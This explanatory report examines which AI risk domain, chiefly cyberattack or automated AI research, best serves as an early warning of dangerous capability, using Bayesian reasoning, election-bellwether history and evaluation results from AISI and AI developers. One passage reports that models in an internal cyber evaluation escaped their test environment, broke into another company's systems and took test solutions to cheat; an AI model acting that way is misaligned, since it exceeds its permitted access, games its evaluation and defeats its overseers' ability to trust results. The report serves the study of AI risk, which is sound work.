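# Which AI risk domain to watch first: choosing leading indicators of dangerous capability

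## What makes one domain a useful warning for others

AI systems that write software, answer scientific questions and operate computers can help people do serious harm, and some researchers worry about systems that do harm on their own. A *risk domain* is one kind of harm that AI could cause or enable. In cyber attack, a model finds and exploits weaknesses in software and networks. In biological weapons, a model helps people make and release a dangerous pathogen. In automated AI research, a model does the work of the people who build AI, which could speed up progress in all the other domains. Autonomy is the ability of a system to gather resources and keep operating without human involvement. Persuasion is the ability to change what people believe or do, more cheaply or effectively than human campaigners can.

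Lists of domains differ a little. Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment think tank, sorted earlier proposals under four headings in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024). He grouped chemical weapons with biological ones and gave AI research no heading of its own, though AI research is one of the six dangerous capabilities he proposed to watch.

Testing every domain properly is slow and expensive, and some of the most informative tests are too dangerous to run. It would therefore help if progress in one domain gave early warning of progress in the others. Coding and cyberattack are the domains usually proposed for this. Whether any domain can give such warning is partly a question about AI and partly an ordinary forecasting question. Discussing the forecasting question requires some terms.

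### The terms

A *capability threshold* is a stated level of ability at which a developer or government treats a model as dangerous in one domain. The wording tends to be loose. For example, one threshold in Google's Frontier Safety Framework, as Karnofsky quoted it in 2024, covered a model "capable of significantly enabling a non-expert to develop known biothreats". "Significantly" can't be measured directly, so the date a model crosses a threshold depends partly on when somebody decides that it has. This matters when comparing dates across domains.

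*Uplift* is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with the tools they already had. Karnofsky describes an experiment that would measure it for weapons. Determined, reasonably talented people with some time and money but no relevant expertise would get basic equipment, search engines, textbooks and the model. A control group would get everything except the model. If 30% of the first group and 10% of the control group succeeded (invented figures), the uplift would be 20 percentage points. A model can answer every question correctly and still provide almost no uplift if a search engine would have done as well.

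A model's *time horizon* is the length of the tasks it completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%, measured by how long they take a skilled person. A model with a 50% time horizon of four hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person four hours, though the model itself may need only ten minutes. Its 80% time horizon will be shorter, because it reaches that success rate only on easier tasks.

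A *leading indicator* is a measurement that tends to change before the event it is used to predict. A *bellwether domain* is a risk domain whose progress serves as a leading indicator for other risk domains. *Reconsidering Bellwether Locations in U.S. Presidential Elections* (Gimpel, Reeves and Trende, 2022) traces the word "bellwether" to the lead sheep, which wore a bell that let the shepherd follow the flock by ear when it was out of sight.

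*Lead time* is the time between a signal in the watched domain and another domain crossing a threshold. *Response time* is how long developers, governments or defenders need to act on the signal.

### Three tests and a deadline

Dangerous capability in a bellwether domain has to be cheap to measure reliably and has to increase early, and an increase there has to make increases in other domains more likely.

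Dangerous capability is much harder to measure in some domains than in others. Karnofsky's weapons experiment can't be run in full, because the participants would have to produce and release a weapon. Researchers can approximate it with a harmless pathogen that poses similar laboratory problems, but they still have to recruit participants and wait for them to do the work. For cyber attack, he suggests a test that also takes considerable effort but can be much closer to the actual danger. Specialists use a model to attack organisations that have agreed to it, as commercial penetration testers already do, and then report how they got in.

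A warning is early only if somebody learns of the change before models cross the other thresholds. If a model acquires an ability in March but nobody tests it until September, the warning comes six months later than it could have.

The hardest requirement to meet is that progress in the watched domain should raise the odds of progress in others, and people excited about a promising candidate tend to overlook it. It could hold in two obvious ways. Progress in the watched domain might *cause* progress in others, as it would if automated AI research produced better models for every purpose. Or the same improvements might drive progress in all of them, with the watched domain reaching its threshold sooner. If neither is true, the order in which the domains moved is a historical accident, and there is no reason to expect it to repeat.

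These requirements can conflict. AI often progresses early in a domain because training data are plentiful or a computer can check the answers in seconds. Those advantages are a reason to doubt that success there carries over to domains where data are scarce and checking an answer takes weeks in a laboratory.

The warning's lead time must also exceed the time needed to respond, which varies by response. A signal that comes eight months before a second domain crosses its threshold may leave plenty of time to restrict who can use a model, but not to build a security programme that takes two years. Karnofsky's examples of demanding precautions would mostly be slow to put in place. Protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against well-resourced thieves could take a lot of advance planning, and training models to refuse harmful requests reliably was, when he wrote,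 an unsolved research problem with no guaranteed completion date.

### How far a signal should move an estimate

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the third test exact. Write C for "the second domain crosses its threshold within a year" and S for "the signal appears in the watched domain". Then

P(C given S) = P(S given C) × P(C) ÷ [P(S given C) × P(C) + P(S given not-C) × P(not-C)]

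A signal that appears before most crossings can be a weak indicator if it is also common when no crossing is coming. Suppose the chance of a crossing is 20% before anyone looks at the signal, and the signal appears in 90% of cases where a crossing is coming and 60% of cases where none is. Out of 100 cases, 20 lead to a crossing, and 18 of those show the signal. Of the 80 that do not lead to a crossing, 48 also show it. A crossing therefore follows in 18 of the 66 cases with the signal, so seeing it raises the chance of a crossing only from 20% to about 27%.

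If the false alarms fall so that the signal appears in only 10% of the cases without a crossing, and nothing else changes, the signal appears 18 times before a crossing and 8 times otherwise. A crossing then follows 18 of the 26 signals, or 69%.

| | Signal appears if a crossing is coming | Signal appears if not | Chance of crossing after the signal | Chance of crossing if no signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
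| Common signal | 90% | 60% | 27% | 6% |
| Selective signal | 90% | 10% | 69% | 3% |

Both signals catch the same 90% of crossings and differ only in how often they would have appeared anyway. Early movement in one domain is therefore weak evidence about the others if it would have happened in nearly any plausible future. People who argue for a bellwether usually stress how reliably it precedes the danger, but readers also need to know how often it moves and nothing follows.

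The last column shows that even the common signal is informative when it fails to appear, since the chance of a crossing then falls from 20% to 6%. So the signal can provide decent reassurance while it is absent, even if it is a poor alarm. But that reassurance ends once the signal appears, which will probably be soon because the signal is common.

A rise from 20% to 27% in the chance of an event changes only some decisions. On a simple count of expected losses, a precaution is worth taking when the chance of the event is higher than the precaution's cost divided by the damage it would prevent. A precaution that costs a tenth of the damage is already worth taking at 20%, so neither signal changes the decision. One that costs half the damage is not worth taking at 20% or 27%, but is worth taking at 69%. The weak signal matters only for precautions that cost between 20% and 27% of the damage.

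How useful a warning is also depends on the forecast window. If the watched domain always crosses its threshold exactly three years before the second domain does, predictions that the second will cross within the next year will be wrong for the first two years after the signal. An early signal can support a forecast of "within a few years" and be nearly worthless for "within a year", so a claim that one domain is a bellwether for another needs to specify the window.

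### Bellwethers chosen in hindsight

All of this assumes that someone knows the 90% and the 60%. In practice, people estimate them from past results, often after noticing that one candidate indicator has a very good record. American election journalists ran into this problem decades ago, when they searched the returns for counties that had repeatedly backed the winning presidential candidate and visited them before the next election to predict the national result.

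In 1975 the political scientist Edward Tufte and his student Richard Sun asked whether such counties predict anything, using three definitions of a bellwether. An "all-or-nothing" bellwether had voted for the winner in some number of consecutive elections. A "barometric" bellwether had come within 2.5 percentage points of the national division of the vote each time. A "swingometric" bellwether had matched the national change in the vote since the previous election, whatever its own level of support. They answered the question of whether bellwether districts exist with "No, at least not if they are chosen before the fact" (reprinted in Tufte 2008, *Data mining coincidences*).

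The all-or-nothing counties had no predictive value. The barometric ones did somewhat better, but not well enough to rely on. Thirty-five counties met the barometric standard in all eight elections from 1936 to 1964. In 1968, according to figures that Gimpel and colleagues take from the original paper, 14 of them came within 2.5 points again, another 10 came within 5, and the remaining 11, nearly a third, missed by more than 5.

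Gimpel and colleagues repeated the exercise with another half-century of election returns. A county that had picked the winner ten times in a row was only about 3 percentage points more likely than other counties to pick the next one. A county that had picked just the last two winners was less likely than others to pick the next one. Of the 19 counties that had picked every winner since 1980, 18 picked the loser in 2020.

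The false-alarm problem is again part of the explanation. Republicans have carried between 71% and 89% of counties in every presidential election since 1980 except 1992 and 1996, whether they won or lost, so a typical county appeared to predict the result whenever a Republican won. In 2020 Joe Biden won with 17% of counties, and the long records of picking the winner ended together because the pattern of party competition that produced them had changed.

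Barometric counties, however, do tend to stay barometric. A county that came within 2.5 points of the national vote in both 2012 and 2016 had a 47% chance of doing so again in 2020, compared with 2% for other counties. The estimate is rough (the 95% confidence interval runs from 24% to 71%), and a county can stay close to the national vote without backing the winner. Still, the result suggests that a measure of how closely two things track each other holds up better than a count of right and wrong predictions. For AI, that would favour comparing scores in two domains across many models over relying on the order in which models crossed a few thresholds.

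The analogy with AI is imperfect. There are more than 3,000 American counties but only about five risk domains, so it is less likely that one of the domains would have a perfect record by luck. But there have been a couple of dozen presidential elections since the 1930s, and there is only one history of AI. Some domain has to come first in that history, and whichever it was will look like a bellwether afterwards. The analyst can also choose the test and the threshold within each domain, which restores much of the chance of a lucky match that the short list removed. Tufte's remedy is genuinely predictive replication, which here means that anyone proposing a bellwether names in advance the domain, the measurement, the event it should precede and the time window, and then counts the misses.

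### Canaries and tripwires

Tufte and Sun also complained that nobody knew the mechanism behind bellwether counties. The first detailed method for finding warning signs in AI, presented in *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021), starts from mechanism. The title refers to the birds that coal miners took underground to detect bad air. Others, including the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, had already used the image for AI, and a first version of the method had appeared in *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020).

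The method begins with an event that someone wants to foresee. Researchers ask specialists what obstacles stand in its way and turn each one into a milestone. The specialists then draw a map in which an arrow from A to B means at least that progress on A allows further progress on B. Milestones with many outgoing arrows are canaries because they allow progress on many others. Bottlenecks are also canaries, because the path to some important later milestone has to pass through them.

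For a trial run, Cremer and Whittlestone took high-level machine intelligence as the event, meaning AI that matches an average adult on the mental abilities that economically relevant tasks require. They drew their milestones from interviews with 25 experts and identified three candidate canaries: the ability to form abstract, separable representations of an input; flexible memory; and the ability to reason about things that are not visible in a scene, such as number or intention. They drew the map's arrows themselves, without the panel that the method calls for, and said the map was far from definitive.

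These three are hard to measure, which weakens them as warning signs. The point at which a system acquires flexible memory, for example, is even vaguer than the point at which it crosses a capability threshold. But the method gets the order of work right. It requires an explanation of why A should lead to B before anyone looks at a track record, and it records that explanation as an arrow that later evidence can contradict.

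Cremer and Whittlestone would rather watch a few canaries that turn out to mean nothing than miss a large change, so they suggest a low threshold for what counts as a canary. That is sensible if the response to a canary is closer monitoring or a public debate, which are the responses they mostly have in mind, but much less so if the response is to halt a product. They also concede that the scheme depends on a gap between one milestone and the next, and that in some cases a canary might lead to very rapid progress on whatever follows, leaving hardly any time to respond.

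By December 2024, when Karnofsky wrote about "if-then commitments", interest had moved from mapping research to triggering action. An if-then commitment is a promise that if a model has a given capability, certain protections must be in place, even if that means delaying the model. The capability that triggers the protections is the tripwire, which is close to what "capability threshold" means in this report. Karnofsky disclosed that he is married to the president of Anthropic, one of the companies that had adopted such a policy.

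He proposed five criteria for a good tripwire:

- It connects to a plausible account of how the capability would lead to harm.
- The protections needed to make the risk low could be difficult ones. (If they are quick and cheap, nobody needs a commitment years ahead.)
- The potential damage without them is very high: some real chance of a catastrophe costing over $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one over $10 billion.
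- The description is specific enough to guide the design of the hardest realistic test, which he calls a "limit eval".
- The capability might emerge relatively soon.

These criteria are for choosing dangers, not a bellwether, since a capability could meet all five and still be the last of the set to arrive. Karnofsky introduces the bellwether idea in a side remark, saying he left some capabilities off the list because another tripwire seemed a good proxy or early warning for them. For instance, he kept automated AI research partly as an early indicator of research ability in other fields. He gives reasons for expecting that order but no measured false-alarm rate, and in 2024 there was hardly any data to compute one from.

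His distinction between easy tests and limit evals fits the arithmetic above. Easy tests were enough while models were failing them, because a model that fails one, such as answering questions about pathogens, is almost certainly far from the threshold. Passing shows little, since many harmless models also pass.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and human researchers directed and checked. It calls AI's acceleration of AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains. It also gives concrete triggers for rethinking plans, such as AI systems completing multiweek software projects on their own. But it says that several imperfect signals together matter more than any one definitive metric.

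Bayes' rule supports them if, once we know whether a crossing is coming, the appearance of one signal doesn't change the chance that the others appear. Suppose five such signals are each as weak as the common one in the table. If all five appear, the chance of a crossing rises from 20% to about 66%, nearly as high as the single selective signal raises it. If the five always appear together because one underlying improvement drives them all, four of them add no information, and the chance rises only to 27%, the same as with one signal.

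## The case for watching coding and cyber

Coding and cyberattack skills are cheaper to measure than the other candidates. Running a program shows whether it works, and a simulated break-in either reaches its target or doesn't. People who favour these domains as leading indicators add that models have improved at them quickly. They also expect the underlying abilities, such as planning a long task and recovering from mistakes, to help with most other kinds of harm. The evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence about ease of measurement and speed of improvement.

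### Cheap tests and real targets

A common cyber test is the capture-the-flag exercise, or CTF, in which a model must find a weakness in a small test system and retrieve a hidden string of text. A computer can grade the result instantly by checking the string. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an association of large AI developers, describes automatically graded tests as scalable and efficient, though it considers tests led by human experts more adaptable. An evaluator who has built a CTF can run it several times on every new model, on the day the model arrives. Karnofsky's weapons experiment would need new participants and weeks of laboratory work for each model.

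Human completion times put coding and cyber results on a common scale. A task that takes an expert three hours means roughly the same thing in both domains, whereas a 70% score on a cyber test can't be compared directly with a 40% score on a coding test.

The cyber skills a model shows in a test are also close to ones it could use in the real world. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction to dangerous-capability testing from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, points out that models can work directly with code repositories, terminals and networks. It reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing an internal cyber evaluation escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained test solutions that helped them cheat. Only a network boundary had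 separated the test from a real attack. By contrast, a model that writes a flawless laboratory protocol still needs someone with the materials, equipment and practical skill to carry it out.

### Why easy checking also speeds up training

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The model attempts a problem many times, and a program scores each attempt. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make whatever it did in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. This takes a very large number of scored attempts, so the cost of scoring limits how much reinforcement learning a developer can do.

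If a set of software tests takes one minute to run and a laboratory culture takes two weeks to grow (invented figures), one machine can score about 20,000 programs in the time one experiment takes, and the developer can rent more machines. The test scores are also consistent, whereas two people grading the same persuasive essay will often disagree, and training on noisy scores is slower.

A capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge has the same structure as a programming exercise with tests, so a developer can use it to train a model as easily as to evaluate one. This complicates using CTF scores as a warning. The Frontier Model Forum notes that models may solve some of these challenges because public solutions were in their training data.

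CSIS attributes cyber's lead to a threat environment that is digital from start to finish and to AI development that rewards skills that are easy to validate. It offers no data on how much each contributes, though this affects how useful cyber is as a bellwether. If only the digital setting mattered, models might be improving just as fast at biology, with harm from hacking arriving sooner because it requires fewer physical steps. Cyber progress would then be a good guide to skill in other domains. If training is responsible, skill is growing faster in cyber than elsewhere, and a jump there may reveal little about biology. CSIS thinks both are at work and concludes that models do not become more dangerous evenly across domains as they become more intelligent.

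### How fast cyber ability has grown

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has tracked their cyber ability since 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025. In early 2023, models succeeded half the time on cyber tasks that take a human expert less than ten minutes. By mid-2025, they succeeded as often on tasks that take over an hour. AISI estimated that the length of tasks models could complete at this rate doubled roughly every eight months. It called this doubling time an upper bound, so the real pace could have been faster.

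In May 2026 AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* updated the estimate and described the test behind it. Each task is narrow and requires a model to find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system, with skills such as reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from September 2025, had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes.

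AISI limited every model to 2.5 million tokens per task, tokens being the small chunks of text that models read and write. It set the limit low because, without it, recent models pass so many of the tasks that their success rate never falls to 80%, and their horizon can't be measured.

In February 2026 AISI estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. In November 2025 it had estimated a doubling time of eight months, at both 50% and 80% success. The horizon would grow about 2.8-fold in a year at the slower pace and nearly sixfold at the faster one. Part of the difference comes from the period chosen. The earlier estimate included models from 2023, while the newer one starts with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Leaving out any single model keeps the newer estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

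Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. Getting from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to eight hours takes about five doublings, which would have taken until late 2028 at one doubling every eight months and until the summer of 2027 at one every 4.7 months. By May 2026, Mythos Preview was completing all six of AISI's longest tasks, which take experts eight hours or more, on every attempt and within the token limit. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI lifted the limit. This comparison is rough, because the trend line need not pass exactly through Sonnet 4.5 and six tasks are too few to fix a horizon, but the models were clearly more than a year ahead of both trends.

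AISI would not say whether the two models' results marked a new trend or an isolated break. The longest task in its test suite takes an expert 12 hours, so the suite could not show how long a task would have to be before either model started to fail.

### Attacks from start to finish

A CTF usually tests one skill at a time, but a real attack combines many, so AISI also uses cyber ranges. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from reconnaissance to complete control. AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. The other early range, Cooling Tower, is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In both, the model starts with access to the network.

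In December 2026 AISI reported results from a much harder range, Zero Energy. Together the results run as follows.

| Range | Model | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, first report | 2 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
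| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | none |
| Cooling Tower | GPT-5.5, first report | none |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The first GPT-5.5 results come from Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

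Mythos Preview's rise from 3 to 6 successes in ten attempts on The Last Ones could be luck. If its true success rate were 45% both times, two sets of ten attempts would still differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The average number of steps completed is a better guide because it includes progress made in failed runs. In April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview's failure on Cooling Tower in April didn't show how well it could attack industrial equipment, because the model got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the range.

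AISI meant its Zero Energy cyber range to last, so it has stronger security than The Last Ones and no built-in route for a model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the result as a rapid advance since April. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, while AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

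Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* notes that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the test. A Romanian report, CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, relays AISI's statement that cyber progress exceeded its forecasts, even though it raised them throughout the year. AISI has some of the best data on cyber and still could not predict progress there to the end of the same year, which is a reason for caution about inferring the future of biology or AI research from cyber.

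GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy every time, and its successor passed every time it finished. If only complete runs are counted, the pass rate jumped from zero to 100%. This is also a problem, because a good leading indicator would have risen gradually.

Other tests still have room for higher scores. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a private laboratory that tests models for developers and governments, compares the same two models on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges about finding unknown weaknesses in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra raised the success rate from 14% to 63% on challenges graded Easy, from 15% to 30% on Medium and from 17% to 39% on Hard. Neither model solved any in the top grade, Elite. Both did better on Hard than on Medium, which suggests that the grades don't match how difficult the challenges are for models. AISI gives a similar warning about human completion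 times, because models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly and easily complete others that people find hard.

### Whether coding comes before cyber

If cyber skill grows out of coding skill, watching coding might give even earlier warning. The main evidence for this link is Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a general-purpose model that performs strongly overall but is "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". According to the same team's report, as quoted by the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz, Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to have these capabilities. They followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy.

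If this is right, coding and cyber have the kind of link that Cremer and Whittlestone's maps require, running from the first to the second. A developer could then end up with a model that can attack computers without having taught it to. The industry already works partly on this assumption. The Frontier Model Forum includes SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real faults in open-source software, in its list of cyber benchmarks because Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all cited it.

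If the account is wrong and training on cyber tasks produced much of the jump, it reflects one company's choices. Another company's model might code equally well but lack the cyber skill. Coding scores would then be a poor early sign of cyber danger, and cyber scores would be a poor sign of anything more general.

Outsiders can't verify what Anthropic trained on, and "explicitly" doesn't rule out indirect training. Ordinary coding practice includes finding and fixing faults, which is a large part of finding weaknesses to exploit. But some independent evidence supports Anthropic's account. The research organisation Epoch AI relays the observation that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. Two companies reaching a similar level within about two months fits a general improvement better than a special effort by one of them, although both could have trained on cyber tasks.

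Using results from METR, a research non-profit, AISI calculated that the 80% time horizon for software engineering had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. Including Mythos Preview shortens the doubling time only to 4 months, whereas the model was far above the trend on cyber tasks. That could mean its cyber skill rose more than its coding skill, which would count against Anthropic's account. The evidence is weak, because one extra model can't move a fitted trend very far and METR's tasks were becoming too short to measure the newest models.

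Similar doubling times don't show that coding leads, because two domains can improve at the same rate whether one is a year ahead or neither is. The Frontier AI Trends Report allows a rough comparison of levels. In mid-2025, the best models completed software tasks that take people an hour or more over 40% of the time, and cyber tasks that take about an hour half the time. The two sets of tasks differ and many of the human times are estimates, but these results don't suggest that coding is well ahead.

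Better coding skill could make a model better at cyberattacks and still give almost no advance warning, because both abilities may be present as soon as training ends. A developer that sees a jump in coding scores therefore has good reason to run its cyber tests immediately.

### Undefended networks

The most common objection to the range results is that The Last Ones and Cooling Tower had no active defenders or defensive tools. Models also were not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI said in April that it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

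Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no security team and no human or AI response to incidents. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a Windows security feature that didn't work well in the simulation was also off. A configuration mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, although they still had no login credentials. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, said the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

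Haigh noted, however, that the simulated network may be more secure than many that companies run. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British business networks on their own.

Practitioners outside government criticize the tests more harshly. In *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater, co-founder of the AI security company Armadin, told Axios that current tests cover only the bare fundamentals and are very far from measuring whether a model can do something dangerous in a real environment. His company sells more realistic testing, so he has a financial interest in this claim, but AISI's own caveats suggest the same.

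How much the lack of defenders matters depends on how the score is used. Evaluators need defenders in the test to decide that a model has crossed a threshold for attacking well-defended targets, but they can detect rising ability with any test on which better attackers tend to score higher. An undefended range works for this purpose until models complete it every time. After that, it can no longer show which of two models is more capable, though a range with defences still could.

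### Scores that depend on the budget

Every horizon and completion rate above was measured at a particular token budget. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens on its narrow tasks and up to 100 million on the early ranges, where models were still improving at the limit. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times the allowance on the narrow tasks. At the same price per token, 2.5 million tokens would cost less than $6, and a serious attacker would very likely spend more.

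AISI uses a fixed token budget to make models comparable. But it found that recent models benefit more from extra tokens than older ones did, so a low limit holds back the newest models most and makes progress look slower than it is. The 4.7-month doubling time is therefore more likely to understate than overstate the growth in what models can do with a large budget.

This weakness is manageable in an indicator if evaluators publish the token budget and test at more than one. When a model fails at 2.5 million tokens but succeeds at 70 million, the result is a useful warning, because a later model will probably succeed at lower cost. The median solve of Zero Energy cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

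### A domain that training favours

The hardest objection to answer is that progress in coding and cyber might be large in any plausible future, including those in which models remain mediocre at biology. Developers can train heavily on these tasks because computers can check the answers. These qualities recommend cyber as an indicator, but they could also make progress common whether or not a crossing is coming, like the signal that raised the estimate only from 20% to 27%. Such a signal is most useful while it is absent, and large progress in cyber has already appeared.

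Supporters can reply that the skills that improved look fairly general. On Zero Energy, the models had an objective but no hints. According to the AISI report quoted by Help Net Security, they tested their own guesses by experiment, combined findings from different machines, and made or fixed tools as needed. AISI had not seen this behavior in its earlier ranges. Scientific work involves much the same steps. If Anthropic is right that cyber skill came from better reasoning and autonomy, those improvements should show up in other domains too.

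Gains in a model's ability to experiment would probably show up unevenly across domains. On a computer network, a failed experiment often returns an error within seconds and the model can try again, whereas a biologist whose culture dies after ten days may never find out why. A model that became good at experimenting with fast, clear feedback might be much worse without it, and tests on a cyber range would not reveal that weakness.

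Physical barriers also separate cyber risk from biological risk. CSIS compares a harmful outcome to a gate and an actor's resources to a ladder, with AI able to add missing rungs. AI can supply most of the rungs for a cyberattack. For a biological weapon, it can supply knowledge and planning, but not the materials or the laboratory. The same improvement in a model could therefore enable a criminal group to carry out a cyberattack but leave another group well short of producing a pathogen.

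This gap helps the case for cyber in one respect. If models' skills rise together and physical obstacles delay the harm in other domains, that delay provides the lead time expected of a bellwether. But cyber scores can't be used to estimate how long the delay will last, because that depends on laboratories, suppliers and the people involved.

Cyber should therefore be most informative about other domains where the work happens on computers and results come back quickly. Much of AI research fits that description, since a large part of the job is writing code, running experiments and reading the scores. A model that can test its own hypotheses on an unfamiliar computer network already has some of the skills it would need to help build its successor.

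## The case for watching automated AI research

Automated AI research could speed up progress in every other domain. People who want to watch it first therefore argue that a change there should come before changes elsewhere and shorten the gaps between them.

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes machine-learning research as a potential common cause of the other three risk domains in Google DeepMind's framework: autonomy, biosecurity and cybersecurity. In safety engineering, a common cause is an underlying problem, such as a flood or a loss of cooling, that makes several parts of a system fail at nearly the same time.

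In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, which draws on a two-day workshop with 20 participants, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) worry about "adaptation lag", in which models improve inside a company faster than its staff can test new safeguards or governments can notice the change. They treat the arrival of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) with strong research skills as a natural deadline for safeguards, and they think most of these safeguards need over two years of preparation. They are highly uncertain whether rapid self-improvement will happen.

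### A cause and a correlate

Two pumps in a basement may tend to fail together when it floods. If one stops, the other may be about to stop too, or the first may just have a worn bearing. Rising water is the more reliable warning because it threatens both pumps.

Heavy training on coding and cyber tasks could raise scores on them without improving other abilities. Faster AI research has broader effects, since a developer can apply it to any ability it wants to improve. Measuring the speed of research also gives some idea of how large those effects will be. If research runs twice as fast, progress in whatever depends on it should also double in speed, apart from bottlenecks in each domain.

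Human researchers with more computing power could build a model that crosses a threshold for dangerous biological capability before AI does much of the research, so a low reading on automated AI research is weak reassurance.

Automated research affects the other domains by making models improve faster, and evaluators can try to measure the pace of improvement directly. If they succeed, the share of research that AI does is a useful warning only if it rises before improvement speeds up.

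### What the measures count

Most of the published figures come from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* covers the company's code and a test in which Claude speeds up a training program. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates the share of the company's AI research that AI performs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how its researchers use agents.

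| Measure | What it counts | Earlier value | Later value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged code, Anthropic | Share of lines added to the company's codebase that Claude wrote | Low single digits, before February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 |
| Training-code task, Anthropic | How many times faster Claude makes a small training program run | About 3, May 2025 | About 52, April 2026 |
| R&D Automation Index, Anthropic | Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |
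| Agent-workdays, OpenAI | Agents' running time per workday of human labour | Below 1, before June 2026 | 3.1, mid-August 2026 |

The code share is easy to collect but hard to interpret. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. The share also can't exceed 100%, so it has little room left to reflect further change.

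In the training-code task, Claude repeatedly rewrites and times a program that trains a small AI model, and the new version must pass the same correctness checks. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the program four times faster. Anthropic cautions that the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so the 52-fold figure is useful mainly for comparison with earlier models. A computer scores every attempt, which favours models here as it does in coding and cyber tests.

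The Index comes closer to what the argument needs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, it uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL3, the model does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, the "leads" level, it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic examined Slack messages and other internal work records and placed over 90% of the work at AL3 or above, with none at AL5. But the boundary between AL3 and AL4 is a matter of judgement. If much of the work was just below that boundary in February, a modest improvement in Claude could have produced the jump to 26%.

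In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, over half of the agents' successes needed at least one human intervention. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had grown too.

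Choosing what to try next is harder to score. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone down an unproductive path, showed models only the work up to that point and asked them for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. The figure for the best model of November 2025 was 51%. Models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well. The score depends heavily on which moments Anthropic selected, so neither the 64% nor the 20% shows how the model compares with a researcher on an ordinary day. The rise from 51% to 64% is still informative.

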